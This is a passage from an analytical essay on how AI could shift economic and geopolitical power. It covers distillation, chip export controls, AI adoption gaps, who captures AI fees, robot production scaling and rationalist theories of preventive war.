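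A lab can also train its model on the answers of a better one, a method loosely called distillation. About four billion tokens (pieces of words) of output can transfer much of DeepSeek R1's skill to another model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Ho guesses that distillation cuts the computing power a lab needs severalfold, but less than tenfold. It works less well for smaller models. On a test of hard science questions, R1 scores 72%, a distilled model nearly as large scores 62%, and a very small one scores 34%.

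A rough calculation supports his guess. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms improve threefold a year, so the effective computing power of the most advanced labs grows about tenfold a year. A lab with a tenth of their computing power would therefore trail by about a year if it gained nothing from copying. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, which is the lag expected from a 3.8-fold gap in computing power. If the actual gap is tenfold, copying and more efficient use of computing power would have made up the remaining factor of about 2.6.

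Distillation depends on being able to use the better model, so a leader that kept its best models for itself or for selected customers would make distillation much harder. Ho thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and that it could widen if the leading labs use their own AI to speed up their research.

### What chip export controls have changed

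American export controls limit which AI chips companies may sell to China, and China has been slow to replace the restricted chips with its own. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the Horinger centre's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, a common unit based on Nvidia's H100 AI chip, and projects 141,000 by early 2028.

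The gap in chip production is much larger. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies them with data quickly. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so the total gap is roughly 200-fold. For 2028, it estimates that Nvidia will have 11 times as much memory and get nine times as much computing power per gigabyte, a gap of about 100-fold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory that year, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

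China has more computing power than Huawei's output suggests, though it is hard to say how much more, because Chinese companies also buy and smuggle in foreign chips and rent others in data centres abroad. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk hopes that the American government secretly keeps a credible estimate, and recommends requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

The controls can explain only part of the gap, since China would probably have fewer chips than the United States even without them. But they seem to limit China's computing power. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says that software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so Chinese developers will probably keep choosing Western chips when they can get them. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the American think tank CFR, estimates that selling China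 three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. CFR wants to keep the controls, but its estimate is consistent with Epoch's production figures.

In the longer term, the controls could have the opposite effect, because they give Chinese companies a reason to improve their own chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run some popular models and are beginning to train new ones.

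So far, a shortage of chips has probably limited China's use of AI more than any lack of knowledge about how to build it. If AI does most of the work in an economy, the number of chips determines the size of the workforce. A country that matches the leader's models after four months but has a tenth of the chips can run only about a tenth as many AI workers. Export controls could therefore open a large gap in output even if the countries' best models stayed only a few months apart.

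### Who uses AI

Access to AI has spread quickly, partly because open-weight models are cheap. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a feedback loop in which low prices and published weights attract users around the world to Chinese models, and their use leads to improvements that attract more users. People have built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

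The cheap models have also become useful for work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1 in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

AI use varies much more between countries than access does. Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who used a generative AI product in each period. The 2025 figures come from an earlier Microsoft report (2026). "Global North" and "Global South" roughly mean rich and poorer countries.

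| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |

The gap in AI use between the Global North and the Global South has widened in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but the ratio between their rates of use has hardly changed. At its pace over these periods, the South would need about four and a half years to reach the North's current level. By comparison, the forward-looking lag between Chinese and American models is less than a year.

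Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computing needed to use AI. The gap in AI use between rich countries and others is much wider where GDP is below about $20,000 per person. Language also affects use. In Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little text for AI to learn from, use is low even after allowing for income and internet access. Use grew fast in South Korea, Thailand and Japan in early 2026, partly because AI had become better at Asian languages.

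These figures are a poor measure of productive use, because they count a student who asks one question the same as an accountant who uses AI all day. Microsoft estimates them by scaling up activity on its own products to whole populations. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that coverage is weak in Russia, Iran and parts of China. IMF researchers have also found that poor countries use AI less, but they too relied on data from Windows devices, so their result doesn't independently confirm the pattern.

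Even if all countries used AI equally, poorer countries would gain less because they have less of the office work that AI helps with most. Studies cited by the Bank for International Settlements found productivity gains of 10% to 65% in jobs such as programming, consulting and professional writing, according to the Greek news site Dnews.

A lag of years in putting AI to productive use creates a large gap in national output at much lower growth rates than a lag of months in AI models does. If the leader's output grows by 18% a year, a four-month delay puts the leader only 6% ahead, while a five-year delay gives it 2.3 times the follower's output. A four-month delay has a comparable effect only if output doubles about every three months.

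### Would copying keep pace with an automated leader?

All this evidence comes from a period when people still do much of the research in every country. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about what would happen after one country automated its research.

Davidson expects technology to spread widely by default. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. A government that banned these sales would cost its companies a great deal of revenue and might drive their customers to Chinese competitors. Sales would also help others copy the technology, because developers can train on the answers of any AI they can use over the internet, and engineers can take apart a robot or a chip. Even announcements can help them. When OpenAI presented o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better the longer it worked on a problem,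 and Davidson thinks this alone made o1 much easier to reproduce.

Kokotajlo replied that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If AI made the leader 100 times faster, engineers elsewhere would still need months to buy a new product, take it apart and work out how to manufacture it, and by then the copy would be obsolete.

He also expects fewer leaks, because once AI systems do the research, hardly anyone will need to know the secrets, and foreign governments will have few people to bribe or recruit. A leader with better AI could also defend itself better against hacking. Davidson accepted that spying would decline, but doubted that it had ever accounted for much of the spread of technology. He thought other labs learned more about o1 from OpenAI's publications and sales than from spies.

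Davidson's main objection was that AI should speed up copying as much as it speeds up invention. Someone who copies a product starts with more clues than its inventor had, so it would be odd if AI helped the inventor more. Kokotajlo agreed that copying might become almost 100 times faster if both countries had equally good AI, but unlike Davidson, he was imagining a leader whose AI was far better than anyone else's.

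The disagreement is therefore mostly about which AI the copiers could use. In the *AI 2027* scenario, when the leader's research runs at 100 times normal speed, a project six months behind still lacks AI as good as the best human researchers. Davidson compared such a lead to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. He accepted that German firms with only Chinese AI might then be too slow to catch up.

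But German firms might be able to rent American AI. If two American developers were about equally advanced, or one developer sold its model through many other companies, competition would make it hard to stop customers from using the AI to copy American products. A single developer that made its own robots and medicines would have a strong reason to forbid such copying. Access to AI services could therefore determine how fast knowledge spreads. The leader could slow copying most by refusing to sell its best AI, but it would lose the income from those sales.

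Recent evidence partly supports both accounts. Competitors imitated o1 quickly, which fits Davidson's account, since they had a product to study. Kokotajlo's account fits better if the leader doesn't release its best models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. A longer delay between internal use and release would give competitors less to copy and make the true lag longer than the published one.

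### A four-month lag at ten times the pace

If the leader's progress became ten times as fast and a follower stayed four months behind, the follower would lack the equivalent of 40 months of progress at today's pace. At today's rate of about 14 points a year on the ECI, the gap would grow from about 5 points to about 47. For comparison, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and GPT-5.5 are 32 points apart.

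Whether the lag would stay at four months depends on what the follower does in that time. Some of the work is research, which AI can speed up. Other parts, such as getting chips or waiting for a training run to finish, depend on physical equipment. Let F be the months that AI can't shorten, V the months of research, and m the factor by which AI speeds up the follower's research. If the leader progresses g times as fast as today, then

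gap in months of today's progress = g × (F + V/m).

The table uses g = 10 and starts with a lag of four months in every row.

| Follower's situation | F | V | m | New lag | Gap in today's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does not speed up copying | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 months | 40 months |
| AI speeds up all the work threefold | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1.3 months | 13 months |
| AI speeds up half the work tenfold | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2.2 months | 22 months |
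| AI speeds up all the work tenfold | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0.4 months | 4 months |

Kokotajlo expects something close to the first row, at least while only the leader has superintelligent AI, and Davidson's argument about copying implies the last row. Even a follower with very good AI ends up in the third row if half of its lag comes from chips and training runs. However, the leader also has to train its models, so if training runs kept taking months, it could hardly progress ten times as fast unless it found improvements that didn't need them. The third row is therefore most plausible when the leader has far more chips than the follower, so export controls could matter more after research is automated than they do now.

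Data on past lags can start to test whether AI speeds up copying as much as it speeds up progress at the frontier. If it does, the lag in months should shrink and the gap in capability should stay the same. If the lag is instead fixed in calendar time, the gap in capability should grow by the same factor as the rate of progress at the frontier.

The results so far are mixed. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Epoch's average gap between open and closed models did not come close to doubling, growing only from seven ECI points to eight. But the lag did not shrink either, and rose from three months to four. These averages are a weak test because they mix many models and cover a period in which people still did much of the research at every lab.

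A better test would track individual breakthroughs. For each new capability, researchers could record when the leading lab first had it internally, when the lab released it, and when a competitor first matched it. Mythos Preview is a good case because the jump in capability was large. If Chinese developers match it around the turn of the year, as scaling01's trend for Moonshot implies, the lag will be nearly nine months, which would give no sign that AI has made copying faster. A much earlier match would be evidence for Davidson's view.

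Measuring the productive use of AI requires more than a count of users. Better data would show how much computing power firms in each country use for AI, which tasks they have automated with it, and whether their output per worker has risen. If firms in poorer countries began automating the same tasks only two or three years after firms in rich ones, Latham-Proença's ten-year lag would look too long. If they bought the same AI services but automated little, AI would be following the old pattern in which a technology arrives quickly but is not used intensively.

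## Where AI-driven output is produced and who owns it

If German firms rent American AI, they will mostly use it on German machines. Forethought expects this to be the usual pattern if the United States leads in AGI, because most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. Davidson concludes that most manufacturing after AGI would happen outside the United States. The pattern would then sustain itself, because robots built in Germany would build the next robots there.

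### A German plant that rents American AI

Suppose a German plant starts using American AI and produces 100 more a year, with no extra materials. It pays the AI company a fee of either 20 or 80. The fee is a German import and an American export, so German GDP rises by 100 minus the fee and American GDP rises by the fee. If Germans own the plant, each country's national income changes by as much as its GDP.

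If Americans own the plant, its after-tax profit counts as American income. Suppose the workers receive 10 of the extra output and Germany taxes profits at 30%. With a fee of 20, the extra profit is 70, of which Germany collects 21 and the owners keep 49. With a fee of 80, the extra profit is 10, of which Germany collects 3 and the owners keep 7.

| Owner of the plant | AI fee | German GDP | American GDP | German income | American income |
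|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 20 | +80 | +20 | +80 | +20 |
| German | 80 | +20 | +80 | +20 | +80 |
| American | 20 | +80 | +20 | +31 | +69 |
| American | 80 | +20 | +80 | +13 | +87 |

With the lower fee, American ownership cuts Germany's gain in income from 80 to 31 without changing its GDP.

Davidson points out that the German government can tax whatever the plant adds to German GDP. But if one American group owned both the AI company and the plant, it could set the fee between them. Raising the fee from 20 to 80 would move 60 of GDP to the United States and cut the German tax bill by 18, even though the plant would make the same goods. Tax authorities normally require related companies to charge each other market prices, but if only one company sold such AI, there would be no market price to compare the fee with.

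The location of the data centre also affects which country's GDP includes the output. If the American company ran its model in Abu Dhabi, the part of the fee that paid for the data centre's services would count towards the GDP of the United Arab Emirates.

### What sets the fee

A plant will pay at most what the AI adds beyond its next best option. If the American model adds 100 and no other model is useful, the American company can charge almost 100. If a competitor sells a model that adds 70 for a fee of 5, the plant could keep 65 with that model, so the American company can charge at most 35. Two companies with equally good models would undercut each other until the fee was close to the cost of running the model. Davidson likewise expects a single American supplier to take most of the gains, but expects the German firms to keep most of them if suppliers compete.

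Open-weight models therefore limit what American companies can charge, even where few firms use them. That limit depends on how much more a factory would pay for a model that is a few months ahead. So far, customers seem willing to pay for the lead. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Because Chinese firms charge much less, their share of use is probably higher than their share of revenue.

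The fees that foreign users pay for AI could alone determine whether the United States passes half of world output. Suppose that AI doubles world output, that a quarter of the new output arises in the United States, and that American companies supply all the AI. If foreign users pay 20% of their gains in fees, the United States gets 40% of the new output (25% at home plus a fifth of the other 75%), and its share of the total rises from 25% to 32.5%. If they pay 80%, it gets 85% of the new output and its share rises to 55%. Its share passes half when fees exceed two thirds of the gains.

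Davidson also asks whether American companies could eventually buy most of the world's physical capital. At four dollars of capital per dollar of output, the capital outside the United States is worth about $384 trillion. At today's prices, the foreign fees in the example would be enough to buy all of it in five years at the high rate ($77 trillion a year) or 20 years at the low rate ($19 trillion a year). The owners would surely ask for more once they saw what their factories could earn with AI, and governments could block the sales.

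Even a monopoly would not necessarily favour American manufacturers. An AI company that sells to both American and German carmakers has no obvious reason to give the American ones a better model.

### If the best machines are not for sale

Kokotajlo agrees that other countries would get a substantial part of the profits if the leader let them tax its factories, and that they would also earn money from labour and raw materials. But he doubts the money would buy them anything important. He imagines one company with superintelligent AI that keeps its best AI and machines for itself and sells only the second best, while everything its competitors offer is far worse.

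As in Kokotajlo's Israel example, sales abroad would pay for the first minerals and machines. Once the company's robot economy could supply itself, the company would no longer need customers, and everyone else's cash would be nearly worthless to it. Kokotajlo therefore weights output by how useful it is for further growth. By that measure, a country could have a high GDP and still fall far behind.

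Davidson replied that money can buy AI and advanced machines, so countries with large tax revenues could join the expansion. He is right if at least two suppliers have nearly equal technology, because any supplier that refused to sell would lose business to its rivals. A sole supplier can refuse, but it gives up income that could have paid for more chips. AI companies currently sell most of their models soon after finishing them, which suggests they earn more by selling AI than they could by keeping it to themselves. That could change if AI became good enough to run a profitable factory without outside help.

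### How fast factories could multiply

All of this depends on how quickly physical production could grow. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses American input-output tables, which list what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate how fast the whole set of industries could copy itself if robots did all the work. The resulting doubling time is about the same as Davidson's.

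The economy would double about once a year if it reinvested all its output. If it reinvested half and consumed the rest, doubling would take 20 months. Replacing fossil fuels with solar and nuclear power at today's costs would make the doubling time closer to two years. Investors would have a strong motive to start, since a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks.

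These rates apply to an economy that already consists mostly of robots and factories. Binder expects total production to take several years to double when starting from today's economy. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

Binder's calculation also uses the production methods of 2017, so it leaves out any later improvement in technology. It measures physical output, not GDP. If a country made ten times as many machines but their price fell by 90%, their total value would stay the same. Fast physical growth could therefore raise a country's capacity to build by much more than it raises the country's share of world output.

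Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, look at the start of such a boom. They estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The tightest limit is the supply of reducers, precision gears that turn a motor's speed into force. Even if every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, they would supply only about 500,000 robots a year.

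Binder expects tens of millions of robots a year within a few years of AGI. The two estimates differ partly because Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and mostly ignore robots that build robots. But even ten million humanoids running around the clock would work only as many hours as 42 million people on a 40-hour week. China alone has more than 700 million workers, so people would probably still do most of the world's physical work in the first years.

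### Whether software or factories come first

In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the growth of physical industry into three phases. First, AI directs human workers. Then robots and factories reproduce themselves without people. Finally, machines build things with atomic precision. They also discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but still win the race to industrial dominance.

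If software improves very quickly while factories barely change, chips and models are the scarce inputs, so their owners can charge high fees that a country with many factories has to pay. If instead AI software levels off and several countries have equally good models, the fees fall, and the gains go to whoever can build and power the most machines.

Construction times would then matter a great deal. Denain and Rivière find that a new factory can take as little as six to nine months in China, but two years or more in most Western countries. Suppose that two countries of equal size would both double their output every year if new factories appeared instantly, which is a growth rate of 0.69. With a delay on every factory, growth is the solution of

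growth = 0.69 × e^(−growth × delay).

A delay of eight months gives a doubling time of 17 months, and a delay of two years gives one of 24 months. After six years, the country that builds faster has two and a half times the output of the other, or 71% of their combined output.

Even if this country started seven months after the other, which is how far Chinese AI models have trailed American ones on average, it would still take the lead after about two years. The example probably exaggerates the difference at first, because American firms can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months, but they would have to build new plants once they had converted the suitable ones.

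### What each economy has now

The United States has most of the world's computing power for AI, while China has far more of the factories, electricity and new robots. The table gives shares of world totals.

| Economy | AI computing power | Electricity generation | Manufacturing output | Industrial robots installed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 14% | 17% | 6% |
| China | about 10% | 32% | 28% | 59% |
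| European Union | under 5% | 9% | 16% | about 10% |
| Gulf states | under 5% | about 3% | 1–2% | under 2% each |

The American and Chinese computing figures are Epoch AI's estimates of where AI computing power has ended up since 2022, based on customs records and domestic production. The other two computing figures come from a chart in a bank's newsletter, MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), and are less reliable. The chart gives 5% for all countries outside the United States, China and the European Union, so the Gulf states must have less. The electricity and manufacturing columns are rounded figures for 2024. The robot shares use data from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* and a world total of 603,000 from Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026).

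China's share of computing power could be somewhat higher than 10%. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the data on verified Chinese systems as a lower bound. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. If the 10% figure excludes all of these chips, the true share would be about 14%.

Ownership of AI computing power is about as concentrated as its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Some of their chips are abroad, so these American companies can earn income from output produced in other countries.

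China's large electricity supply hardly matters for AI yet. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If each one uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, together they use about 2% of the electricity China generates. But capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year. After three more years at that pace, with no gain in efficiency, AI would need about three quarters of China's current supply. A country that could add power stations quickly would then have an advantage. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that constraints from limited grid capacity, permits and political opposition are already tightening in the United States.

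China also makes many of its own robots. Chinese brands sold 55% of those installed there in 2025, Popa reports. Yet its factories still rely heavily on people. China has 166 robots per 10,000 workers, compared with 449 in Germany and 1,220 in South Korea, according to I-Connect007. China would therefore have the most workers to direct in a first phase of AI-guided human labour, and the most jobs to automate afterwards.

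Europe has skilled workers and a large manufacturing sector but little computing power. According to the Carnegie Endowment, its major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about 5% of the world's AI computing power in 2031, and China about 15%. European robot installations also fell by 11% in 2025. Europe would therefore depend on competition among foreign AI suppliers to keep its gains.

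The Gulf states have energy and capital but few workers and factories. Binder argues that in a fully automated economy, a small population would no longer prevent a country from having a large industrial base. The Gulf states would still have to import the first robots and chips. Their location is also a risk. Epoch AI thinks a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it probably wouldn't stop the worldwide expansion.

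### A simulation of China and the United States

Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, simulate the output of China and the United States with AI as a helper and as an independent producer. They find that China could catch up with the United States technologically and perhaps partly overtake it.

Much of the result follows from how the model counts AI workers. It starts with one AI agent for each person who uses generative AI, which gives China 150 million agents and the United States 45 million. Both numbers then grow at the same percentage rate, so China has more than three times as many agents in every year. Dividing the agents according to Epoch AI's estimates of computing power would instead give the United States seven times as many as China.

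Qian and Liu also assume that AI capability spreads faster in China, based on how quickly Chinese people began using the internet between 2001 and 2011. This assumption has a limited effect in their model, because fully mature AI uses its resources only 20% more efficiently than the first AI, which raises the output of AI workers by about 8%. The simulation shows how much China would gain from a large AI workforce, but gives little reason to expect that China would have the larger one.

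### Suppliers that are hard to replace

The American AI company in the German example cannot keep its whole fee either, because it has to replace its chips every few years. Suppose it earns 80 a year and spends 40 of that on chips from Nvidia. Nvidia keeps roughly three quarters of its revenue after paying for production, so about 10 of the 40 goes to its suppliers, mostly in Asia, and the United States keeps about 70 of the 80. GDP does not show this cost because it doesn't subtract the capital that wears out.

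According to Stanford HAI, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip. Its factories need machines from the Dutch company ASML, and South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that the chips require. The American think tank CNAS (2026) considers chip production a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing this year, since new capacity takes years to build. In principle, each of these suppliers could demand a large part of the income from the chips.

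Nvidia currently takes a larger share than TSMC, even though TSMC is harder to replace. TSMC may be keeping its prices low so that its customers don't pay Intel or Samsung to catch up. If AI made each chip ten times as valuable, TSMC would have more reason to raise its prices, and its customers would have more reason to look for another supplier. A supplier that controls a chokepoint therefore profits most when several AI companies are competing for the same chips and nobody can build a substitute soon.

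Trade figures give a rough idea of which countries already benefit. The insurer Allianz Trade estimates that exports of AI-enabling goods reached $3.8 trillion in 2025, according to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. China accounted for 18%, Taiwan for 12% and Hong Kong for 11%. Taiwan's exports of these goods equal about half its GDP, but that figure includes the value of imported components, and Hong Kong mostly re-exports goods made elsewhere. Another insurer, Atradius, cautions that many of these goods have uses besides AI.

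A supply failure would hurt some buyers more than others. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor shocks as the United States. China's large share of manufacturing is presumably one reason, since many of its products contain chips.

### Land, minerals and foreign shares

Robots can build more robots but not more land or copper ore. Binder thinks that scarce minerals would slow growth only slightly, because mining makes up 1% of output. Scarcity could have a much larger effect on who gets the income. If mineral prices rose tenfold while other prices and all quantities stayed the same, mining's share of output would go from 1% to about 9%.

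Binder expects oil to be the first resource to run short, once the economy has grown severalfold. Gulf producers could earn a great deal during that period, but high prices would speed up the switch to electricity. After that, their sunny, empty land might be worth more than their oil, though many other countries have equally suitable land.

A country can also share in the gains by owning shares in foreign companies. Norway produces about 0.4% of world output, but its sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the shares in the world's listed companies. If AI doubled the profits of those companies, Norway's income would rise even if no Norwegian firm used AI. Gulf funds have bought stakes in American AI companies.

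Most countries have no fund of that size, and building one becomes more expensive as share prices rise in anticipation of AI profits. A fund of listed shares would also miss gains that went to private companies. And the government of the country where a company operates can tax its profits, restrict foreign ownership or freeze foreign owners' shares.

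## What a shift in output shares would mean for power between states

A country's share of world output is a natural first guess at its power, because a country that produces more can usually buy more weapons, support more allies and endure longer embargoes. But GDP does not measure some kinds of power, such as a government's ability to freeze foreign owners' shareholdings.

Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, calls GDP perhaps the most common stand-in for national power and warns against relying on it. When Nigerian statisticians updated their methods in 2014, the country's measured GDP rose by 89% overnight, but no serious scholar would conclude that Nigeria had become almost twice as powerful.

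### Gross output and net resources

A large population produces a lot, but it also needs food, education and support in retirement, and only what is left over can pay for armies or research. In *The Power of Nations*, the political scientist Michael Beckley (2018) therefore measures power by net resources, a country's assets minus its liabilities. He thinks gross figures such as population and GDP are misleading and leave out the weaknesses of countries such as China.

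Net resources are hard to count, so Beckley uses a rough index that multiplies GDP by GDP per person. At market exchange rates, American output is about 1.5 times China's, and China has about four times as many people. American output per person is about six times China's, so the United States scores about nine times as high on the index. At purchasing power parity, China's economy is a third larger than America's, but the United States still scores about twice as high.

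AI could make gross output a better measure of power than it is now. Suppose two countries each produce $20 trillion a year, one with 300 million people and the other with 1.2 billion, and each person needs $5,000 a year. After meeting those needs, the less populous country has $18.5 trillion left and the other has $14 trillion, a difference of about a third. If AI raised both countries' output tenfold and needs stayed the same, they would have $198.5 trillion and $194 trillion left, a difference of about 2%. Beckley's index would still give the less populous country four times the other's score. In practice, people in richer countries expect better pensions and health care, so the share of output needed to support a large population would fall more slowly than in this example.

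Output also takes time to become military strength. According to *Material military power*, which covers 1865 to 2019, a measure based on a country's weapons predicts the outcomes of wars better than existing measures do. A country that doubled its output in a year would not immediately have a fleet twice as large, although robot factories could shorten the delay.

Kitchen objects more broadly that different kinds of power don't convert easily into one another, so they can't be added up into a single number. The United States was much stronger than North Vietnam in the 1960s and still failed to get what it wanted. In a contest between hackers, a lead of a few months in AI might matter more than a large lead in GDP, while in a long war the number of factories might matter more than either.

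### Power that shifts before output does

Kokotajlo has argued that AI could bring a point of no return, after which people can do little to change the outcome, before growth in world output visibly accelerates. AI that is good at hacking, persuasion or weapons design could change who holds power before most firms have reorganised around it.

His historical precedent is European conquest. By 1700, European states ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but world growth picked up strongly only around 1850. In 1820, Britain produced about 5% of world output and India 16%, yet Britain's East India Company already controlled most of India.

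Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed. He expected companies to turn new AI into products so quickly that growth would accelerate in the months or years before much better AI arrived. Kokotajlo held his own view tentatively and acknowledged that the point of no return could also come years after growth accelerated. He was mainly worried about people losing control of AI, not about one state overtaking another.

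So far, AI's military uses seem to be ahead of its economic ones. The best models can carry out long simulated attacks on company networks, while American productivity figures show no clear change from past trends. A government that watched only GDP could miss a change in the balance of power.

### From economic dominance to domination

A moderate gap in output leaves the weaker country with ways to compensate. If its rival produces twice as much and spends 3% of that output on defence, the weaker country can match the spending by devoting 6% of its own output. If the rival produces 99 times as much, the weaker country cannot match it, because 3% of the rival's output is nearly three times everything the weaker country makes.

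Even that would not automatically give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. A poor country with nuclear weapons can deter a rich one, and Kitchen points out that nuclear-armed powers have had serious disputes without using significant military force against each other. To dominate such a country, the leader would have to use its wealth to neutralise the weapons, for example by building reliable missile defences. Forethought does not address these military questions, including whether other countries would use force to stop a leader from pulling ahead.

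*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could turn international relations from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, into hierarchy. A government with that much power might not want to dominate its neighbours and could leave them alone, as large countries often do. But its neighbours could not be sure that it would, or that its next government would.

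### Why an expected shift can start a war

War destroys things that the winner could have had intact, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should both prefer a settlement that roughly reflects that outcome. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, gives two reasons why rational governments might fight anyway. They may misjudge each other, because each has reasons to hide or exaggerate its strength. Or they may judge each other correctly but be unable to rely on a deal, because no court can hold a country to its promises once it has become stronger. Political scientists call this second reason the commitment problem.

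Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100 a year, such as influence over a region. The declining country has a 60% chance of winning a war today but will have only a 30% chance once its rival's economy has grown. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the value, leaving the winner with 80 a year.

If the declining country fights now, it can expect 60% of 80, or 48 a year. If it waits, its rival could expect 70% of 80, or 56, from a war and would accept no less in a settlement. That would leave the declining country with at most 44, so it does better by fighting now.

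The rising country can expect only 32 from a war today. Both countries would do better to split the 100 equally for good, and the rising country would gladly promise to do so. But once it could get 56, nothing would stop it from asking for more. As Fearon emphasises, the declining country attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it fears an attack by its rival.

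Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a general condition. If the shift happens in one step and governments care enough about the future, the declining state fights whenever

Δ × (1 − d) > d,

where Δ (delta) is the rise in its rival's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the value that war destroys. In the example, 0.3 × 0.8 is 0.24, which is more than 0.2. If war destroyed a quarter of the value instead of a fifth, the left side would be 0.225 and the right side 0.25, and the declining country would keep the peace.

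Powell shows that a similar problem arises when countries bargain over sources of strength. A country may refuse to give up a mountain pass because its rival could then demand more. In his model, a single concession leads to war only if it shifts the probability of winning by at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the value that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth, the threshold is 25 percentage points. Control of the factories that make nearly all leading AI chips might shift the probability that much, though few mountain passes would.

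### Less time to compensate

The rising country can ease the problem by making large concessions while it is still weak. In the example, it could let the declining country have the whole 100 every year until the balance has shifted. Those concessions are worth more than the declining country would lose afterwards if the shift takes ten years, but not if it takes six months.

How slow the shift must be for the declining country to prefer peace depends on how much governments discount the future. If they value next year's benefits 5% less than this year's, the declining country prefers war only when the shift takes less than about 18 months. This calculation assumes that the declining country's chance of winning falls steadily throughout the shift.

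The size of a country's growth lead determines how quickly such shifts happen. Suppose, as a crude simplification, that each country's chance of winning a war equals its share of the two countries' joint output. For the rising country's chance to go from 40% to 70%, its output has to grow 3.5-fold relative to its rival's. The table shows how large the rising country's growth lead must be before the declining country would rather fight.

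| Share of the value that war destroys | Growth lead that makes war worthwhile, if the stakes stay constant | Growth lead, if the stakes grow by 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 points | 6 points |
| 10% | 20 points | 8 points |
| 20% | 85 points | 34 points |
| 25% | none is enough | none is enough |

Today's growth leads are a few percentage points, smaller than any figure in the table. In Latham-Proença's central scenario, the leading economies grow about 13 percentage points faster than late adopters in year 15, which is enough in two of the cases.

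The last column shows a second way fast growth makes the problem worse. When the stakes grow, most of their value lies in the future, so concessions now are worth less in comparison. If the stakes grew faster than governments discounted the future, early concessions would make almost no difference and only the size of the shift would matter. Explosive growth could therefore leave the rising country with little time to compensate its rival and little of value to offer in that time.

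The rising country can also limit its own future strength. If it kept its chance of winning from going above 60%, for example by letting its rival control some of the new factories, it could expect to keep about 50 a year instead of the 32 it would get from a war. Fearon compares this with "compensation" in older European diplomacy, when states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too.

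### How well the theory fits history and AI

The idea that states fight preventive wars has some historical support. German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia's army would keep getting stronger, and Fearon thinks this made them more willing to risk war. But they apparently hoped at first that Russia would back down, so he doubts that this fear alone caused the war.

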